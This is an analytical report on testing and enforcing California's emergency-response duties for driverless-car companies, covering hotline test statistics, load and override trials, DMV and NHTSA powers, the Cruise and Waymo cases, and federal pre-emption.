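If a tester places 60 calls at random times and the company answers all of them within 30 seconds, the company could still be late on about 5 per cent of its calls.

If the true share of late answers is *p*, the chance that all 60 calls are answered on time is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.9 per cent. If all 60 are on time, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 4.9 per cent, but can't rule out 3 or 4 per cent. Dividing three by the number of calls gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

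Requiring a perfect score also fails many good companies. One that is late on only 1 per cent of calls has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one in 60. Making more calls and allowing a late answer or two is fairer:

| Calls | Late answers allowed | Failure rate that a pass rules out, with 95% confidence | Chance that a company late on 1% of calls fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Above 4.9% | 45% |
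| 93 | 1 | Above 5% | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | Above 5% | 13% |
| 299 | 0 | Above 1% | 95% |

For most purposes, a test of 124 calls that allows two late answers looks like the best choice, though the allowance doesn't make late answers lawful. At two minutes each, the calls would take a dispatcher about four hours.

The calculation holds only if calls are independent and spread across the hours that matter. If only six of the 60 calls come between midnight and 6 a.m., and the company answers all six on time, its failure rate at night could still be as high as 39 per cent. Testers who want to measure night-time performance more precisely need to place more calls at night.

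The caller should also check that the right person has answered, for example by naming a car and asking where it is, whether it is moving and whether the operator can stop it. The measured response time should include any wait for someone who can answer these questions and stop the car. The in-vehicle device should be tested separately, with calls from cars in ordinary service, because a working hotline doesn't show that the device's microphone works beside a fire engine.

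### Testing a surge, a closed area and the override

A load test is needed to show how a company would cope with a citywide blackout, when its remote staff receive requests from hundreds of cars at once. Even 1,000 calls on quiet days would reveal almost nothing about this. To avoid stopping real cars, the company could replay requests recorded during the December 2025 blackout to its remote staff, with the number scaled up to match its current fleet. During the test, a reserve team would handle real requests and emergencies, and dispatchers would place 60 calls over three hours, about three times the hourly rate at which they called Waymo during the blackout.

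The test has to be that long because a small overload takes time to show. If requests arrive 2 per cent faster than staff can clear them, and all of them wait in the same queue, the wait takes about 25 minutes to reach 30 seconds. Testers should also cut the main mobile network for some of the cars, since a real disaster might cut it too. The company shouldn't be able to use advance knowledge of the date to bring in extra staff.

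A geofencing trial would time three things: when the company receives the message, when it sends the order to its fleet, and when the last car leaves the area. The law sets a deadline only for sending the order, but a fire crew cares about when the last car leaves. The trial should send some messages at the same time, as might happen after an earthquake, and include an extension in at least one, to check that cars don't return early. The statute authorises these messages only for an emergency, so the company would probably have to agree to the drill, or the DMV would have to ask for the results as part of an application.

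The override should be tested by ordinary firefighters and police officers who have had only the standard training, preferably some months earlier. Each crew would approach an unfamiliar car in a closed yard, stop it, get any authorisation they need and move it ten metres. Some crews should do this at night and in gloves. If the car has no override, the crew would ask the remote operator to move it.

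The pass marks below are suggestions, including the times for stopping and moving a car, which the law doesn't set.

| Trial | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Random calls | 124 by telephone and 124 through the vehicle, over three months | No more than two late in each set |
| Load test | 60 calls over three hours | No more than one over 30 seconds, and none over a minute |
| Geofencing | Ten messages, three of them sent together | Every order sent within two minutes; no car routed back in before the closure ends |
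| Override or remote movement | 20 crews | All stop the car within a minute; at least 19 move it within three minutes |

The load test uses a one-minute limit because an overwhelmed hotline produces waits of many minutes, not 31 seconds. Because the override trial is small, a company that passes with 19 crews out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. The trial would catch a procedure that most crews can't follow, but could easily miss one that one crew in ten can't follow.

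A load test of 60 calls during one simulated blackout shows only how the company copes with that blackout, with the staff on duty that evening. The DMV would need to repeat the test every year and whenever a fleet grows by, say, a quarter. It should also repeat the override trial when a company introduces a new vehicle or changes how crews take control.

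## Penalties, permit action and federal enforcement

A company that leaves a fire crew waiting faces a sanction only if somebody records the failure and reports it to an agency that can act. In California, the DMV can act through the company's permit. Police can report how a car drives, but cities can't seek the penalties in Senate Bill 1246 until July 2028. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has no rule on answering emergency calls.

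### How a police notice reaches the DMV

A police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of AV noncompliance. The California Assembly Transportation Committee described the process to legislators in June 2026:

1. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the number plate, and the date, time and place, and confirms that the car was driving itself.
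2. The officer leaves the notice in the car, with the registration and insurance documents.
3. The company sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer marked it for priority review, because the driving seemed to put other people in danger of injury, the company has 24 hours.
4. The DMV may ask for video of the stop and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

The committee gave 1 January 2026 as the start date for notices, but Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives 1 July. The July date is probably right because it matches the start of the emergency duties.

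The notice carries no set fine, although reporters have called it a ticket. It fills a gap that police had complained about. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and had no driver to cite. Unlike a human driver, who pays for a ticket and loses their licence after enough of them, a company does not automatically lose its permit however many notices it receives. The committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice.

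The DMV also depends on the company to hand over a complaint about itself, because police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The committee saw no clear way for police to check that a notice had arrived. The deadline is also uncertain. According to Inside Global Tech, the 72 hours start when the company receives the notice, but a paper notice left in an empty car might stay there until the car returns to its depot. A police department could avoid both problems by emailing a copy to the company and the DMV on the same day.

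For emergency crews, the notice mainly covers bad driving. An officer could use it for a car that fails to give way to an ambulance or ignores someone directing traffic. A firefighter can't issue one, so a fire captain whose engine is blocked needs a police officer who saw it happen. The DMV describes the notice as a tool for moving violations. An officer might still try to use it for a slow answer to a call, because section 38751 is part of the Vehicle Code, but nobody at the scene can see when a company sent an order to its fleet.

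### What the DMV can demand and restrict

The DMV's more useful power against a slow hotline is the Preliminary Information Notice, a formal demand for information. According to Inside Global Tech, it can cover traffic violations, operation without a permit, risky behaviour by vehicles and other issues. The DMV could use one to request a list of every emergency call a company received on a given night, including when each call began and when a qualified operator answered. It could then check whether the list was complete against a city's dispatch log. The DMV can also take action against a company solely for failing to reply.

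Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act on anything short of a serious danger. Since April 2026 it has also been able to:

- cut the number of cars a company runs each day, in one area or everywhere;
- restrict where, when, how fast or in what weather they drive;
- require a test driver or support worker on board in certain conditions.

The last of these could help emergency crews considerably. If the DMV required a worker in each car near a large fireworks show, firefighters could talk to that worker directly and avoid most of the problems with hotlines and overrides that night. Staffing the cars would be expensive, so the requirement suits a few predictable events better than ordinary service.

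A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data to show that it has fixed the problem. The grounds for suspending or revoking a permit include an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury and an "imminent hazard". The regulations don't define unreasonable risk. One call answered after 31 seconds would be very unlikely to qualify, but a hotline that failed in every large emergency might.

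The DMV can also refuse a permit. Before it approves deployment, it must be satisfied from the company's testing that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. A company that can't sign the compliance certificate can't renew its permit or expand. Refusal gives the department little leverage over a company that is content with its current permit.

| Tool | Emergency failures it can reach | Cost to the company |
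|---|---|---|
| Notice of AV noncompliance | Driving that breaks traffic law around crews | No set fine |
| Preliminary Information Notice | Any, including slow calls and late fleet orders | Staff time; permit action if it doesn't reply |
| Restriction | Any that the DMV considers a danger to the public | Lost business |
| Suspension or revocation | Serious or repeated failures | Loss of the service |
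| Refusal of a permit or expansion | Any that prevents the company from certifying, or leaves the DMV unsatisfied about safety | Lost growth |
| City lawsuit under SB 1246, from July 2028 | Long obstructions; failure to send a technician or report a fleet failure | Up to $5,000 or $10,000 |
| Federal recall | Faults in the vehicle or its software | The cost of the repair |

The California DMV may take permit action over closed areas "depending on the circumstances", which leaves much to its judgement. A company that sent out its order on time would have a good defence if one car got stuck inside, but a much weaker one if its cars kept driving in.

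### Cruise in 2023

The DMV responded quite differently to Cruise's obstruction of firefighters than to the later pedestrian crash, although the case is often described as Cruise losing its permit for the obstruction.

Within days of the August 2023 approval for round-the-clock paid service, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The collision sent a passenger to hospital, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The DMV had no power to order a smaller fleet and didn't want to stop the whole service, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

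On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to the Assembly committee, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. The committee calls the action a revocation in one place and a suspension in another. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

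The suspension was therefore based on a severe injury and the regulator's doubts about whether it could trust what the company told it. Obstruction complaints had been accumulating for more than a year but had led only to an agreed cut. That cut also followed a collision that injured someone, so it is hard to know whether blocked fire engines alone would have led to it.

The Cruise case is a much better precedent for what happens to a company that misleads the DMV than for what happens to one that blocks emergency crews. A similar case might go differently now, since the DMV could order the 50 per cent fleet cut itself and keep it in place until the company produced better figures.

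According to the committee, Pony.ai was the only other company the DMV had acted against by June 2026. The DMV acted after a crash in this case too, quickly withdrawing Pony.ai's permit when one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. The committee's count also implies that the DMV had taken no formal action against Waymo over the December 2025 blackout.

### Enforcement since 1 July 2026

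Five months after the emergency duties took effect, there is no known case of any agency penalising a company for breaching them.

| Step | Known total, July to early December 2026 | How many concern the emergency duties |
|---|---|---|
| DMV restriction | 1 | 0 |
| DMV suspension or revocation | 0 | 0 |
| Notice of AV noncompliance | No published total | Unknown |
| NHTSA warning letter about emergency crews | 1, to the whole industry | 0; it concerned how the cars behave |
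| New NHTSA investigation or recall over emergency crews | 0 | 0 |

The only restriction is the DMV's order of 11 November barring Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

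Kelety reports that the DMV gave "recurring incursions" into construction zones as its reason. Jonathan Groveman, a department spokesperson, told KQED that the traffic break had contributed, and that earlier restrictions and corrective actions had followed similar incidents on 18 May (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). The department didn't cite a slow call, a late fleet order or a missing override.

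The order still matters to emergency crews because, according to Potter, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars reliably detect and respond to emergency vehicles, as well as construction zones, before they return to the freeways. The DMV issued the order six days after the first November incident, so it can act quickly when it thinks people are in danger. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that it was working with the state to resume freeway trips. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

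The DMV has taken no comparable public step over the Fourth of July fireworks. To prove that Waymo violated a specific duty that night, the department would probably have had to rely on the company's own logs.

### San Francisco's proposed charge

A week after the fireworks, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed making companies pay the city when their cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. ABC7 San Francisco's headline called this a fine, while Chan called it a "cost recovery fee". The difference could determine how much a company pays.

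A fine can be set high enough to deter violations, but a cost recovery fee would normally cover only what the incident cost the city. If a car held up a four-person engine crew for 20 minutes and each firefighter cost $100 an hour, the fee would be about $133. At the same hourly rate, all the time dispatchers spent on Waymo's hotline during the December blackout, two hours and 36 minutes, would come to $260. Neither figure includes the harm to a patient who waited longer for an ambulance, which is why such delays matter.

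In July, Chan's office said the city attorney was drafting the legislation, which would go to the full board in the coming months and might take effect later in 2026. There has been no public sign of a vote since. Governor Newsom signed SB 1246 in September, which may have made the proposal less urgent because the state law gives the city its own way to pursue penalties. But the city cannot use it until July 2028, and it covers obstruction only after 30 minutes. A local fee could take effect sooner and cover shorter delays.

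San Francisco would have to show that its fee didn't amount to local regulation of driverless vehicles, which companies say belongs to the state. They made the same objection to SB 1246, warning of a patchwork of enforcement. San Diego also wants more say. Its council has passed a resolution asking for local control, as reported in San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but the resolution doesn't change state law.

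### Whether fines or records change what companies do

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He saw some validity in the argument that "just keeping score" is enough to motivate a company, and thought the important thing was what happened next.

A rough calculation supports his view of fines. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million trips a month in California, or about 23 a minute on average. If each trip brings in $20, Waymo takes in enough to cover a $500 ticket in just over a minute and the maximum SB 1246 penalty of $10,000 in about 22 minutes. Austin's experience also supports his view, since Waymo paid its school bus tickets on time while the violations continued.

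Records of noncompliance are more likely to influence a company, by embarrassing it, but only if people outside the company can read them. A police officer gives a notice of AV noncompliance to the company, which passes it to the DMV, and the department doesn't appear to publish a running total. Raw totals would also mislead, because the company with the most cars would nearly always look worst. The DMV would need to publish each company's notices per million miles and the share of emergency calls it answered on time.

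Even a good public record probably works mainly by making permit action easier to justify. Halving a fleet that provides a million trips a month would cost the company about $330,000 a day in revenue at $20 a trip, if trips fell in proportion, which equals 33 maximum penalties a day. The loss would continue until the company fixed the problem, whereas a fine is a one-time payment. If the company's hotline can't handle its calls, capping the fleet would also reduce the number of cars that need help. The record is worth keeping because the DMV can act on it, and the fine adds little unless it is far larger, so Koopman's two positions conflict less than they seem to.

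### NHTSA's letter of 8 July 2026

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless systems four days after the San Francisco fireworks. He told them the agency had found a "clear pattern" over several months of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

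He named no company or incident. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* said he clearly meant Waymo. The Reuters report *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) cited local media reports that a Waymo car in Dallas had partly blocked fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May.

In his letter, Morrison told companies to start fixing the problem immediately and to schedule meetings by the end of July to present their solutions. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) gives that date as the deadline for the fix itself, but Morrison set no such deadline. He also set no penalty, though he warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers who didn't deal with significant safety concerns. When Axios wrote about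 the letter in mid-July, the agency hadn't opened an investigation into the issue, though it often does for similar concerns.

In an interview published a week after the letter, Morrison said the meetings would take place in the coming weeks (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). He pointed out that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to drive cars away. NHTSA has published no account of what the companies proposed, so it is unclear whether any of them promised more staff or better software.

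The agency's next public steps were work on guidance and standards. At the end of July, it announced its first update of federal guidance on driverless vehicles since 2017, with a public docket on emergency crews, remote assistance and procedures after a crash, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The agency also began a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering standards body, to develop a national performance standard. Morrison wants tests of "behavioral competencies" in force before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Such a test could put a car in front of a staged fire scene and measure its response.

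NACTO, the association of city transport officials, pressed for more in a related consultation. Its *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) asked NHTSA to deal with crews' inability to move vehicles quickly from emergency scenes. Better guidance would help a company that wants to do well, but companies may ignore it, and a letter and a docket are a mild response to what Morrison himself called a danger to the public.

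### What a federal recall can fix

NHTSA's main power over a vehicle already on the road is the recall. If a vehicle has a defect that affects safety, or doesn't meet a federal standard, the manufacturer has to tell the agency and fix it. A driving system that repeatedly takes cars through fire scenes could well count as defective. Morrison's phrase, "functional insufficiency", is an engineering term for a system whose design is inadequate for the situations it meets. The phrase suggests that NHTSA might treat such behavior as a defect, but it isn't a finding that one exists.

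Waymo's construction-zone recall is a useful comparison because it concerned driving behaviour rather than a broken part. Potter writes that the company stopped freeway trips in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It then resumed freeway service, and in November three cars drove into another closure. The recall led to a fleet-wide software change without requiring proof that a particular driver was at fault, but it didn't guarantee that the change worked.

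Emergency hotlines fall outside these federal powers over vehicles. If a dispatcher waits 50 minutes because a company has too few people on shift, every car in the fleet may still be working as designed. NHTSA could argue that a car that depends on remote help includes the people who provide it, so a staffing shortage is a defect in the system, but this would stretch a law about vehicles to cover staffing. A direct duty to answer calls would be simpler, and creating one at federal level would require legislation such as Kevin Mullin's bill.

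NHTSA has more influence over companies that need its permission. On 30 July it gave Zoox an exemption from federal vehicle standards for 2,500 vehicles over two years, under closer oversight than usual (Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). NHTSA could make working emergency access a condition of such exemptions. That condition would not apply to Waymo's Jaguars, which don't need an exemption because they are ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals.

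### Whether federal law overrides California's rules

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicle design, construction and performance, while states have regulated how people use vehicles on the road. Associations of state officials want to keep that division for driverless vehicles, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. The emergency duties involve both areas of regulation.

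When the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined SB 1246, it set out three ways federal law can displace a state rule. Congress can say so expressly, it can occupy a whole field, or the state rule can conflict with federal law, either because a company can't obey both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The committee concluded in April 2026 that pre-emption was "not an issue" for the time being, since the SELF DRIVE Act hadn't passed.

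Existing federal vehicle safety law expressly limits state rules. Where a federal standard is in force, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with an identical standard. No federal standard covers an emergency override or an outside intercom, so this limit probably doesn't apply to them yet. The greater risk is that a court finds that a state rule conflicts with federal aims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a similar suit over a seat belt because giving carmakers a choice there hadn't been an important federal aim.

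The March version of SB 1246 would have required a steering wheel in every driverless car, and such a law would have been easy to challenge as preempted by federal law. Morrison says that federal standards don't require a steering wheel, and in June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. If the final rule treats freedom from manual controls as a goal in itself, a state requirement for them would be much closer to the claim that was preempted in *Geier* than to the one that was allowed in *Williamson*.

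California's current override rule is legally safer because it applies only to vehicles that already have an override. A company can comply without changing the design of any car, so the rule is mostly about operation. The requirements for a telephone line, its staffing and two-minute geofencing are also mostly about operation, because none of them requires a part in the vehicle.

The two-way voice device is the requirement most exposed to federal pre-emption, because it is equipment that the state requires in the car. Inside Global Tech identifies it as a possible target, along with the light or other visual indicator that shows when the car is driving itself. If a court struck down the voice-device requirement, a firefighter could still use the telephone line, but would have to find a phone and identify the car. SB 1246 will add a harder case in 2028, when remote staff must be able to move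 or shut down a commercial vehicle that has no controls. That rule covers what employees can do, but a company may have to redesign the vehicle to comply.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these duties. A national performance standard could change the legal position, because state rules on the same aspect of performance would then have to match it. It would be most likely to displace rules about how the car itself responds to sirens, cones and hand signals. A federal test of whether a car stops for a fire engine would not cover how quickly its owner answers the phone.
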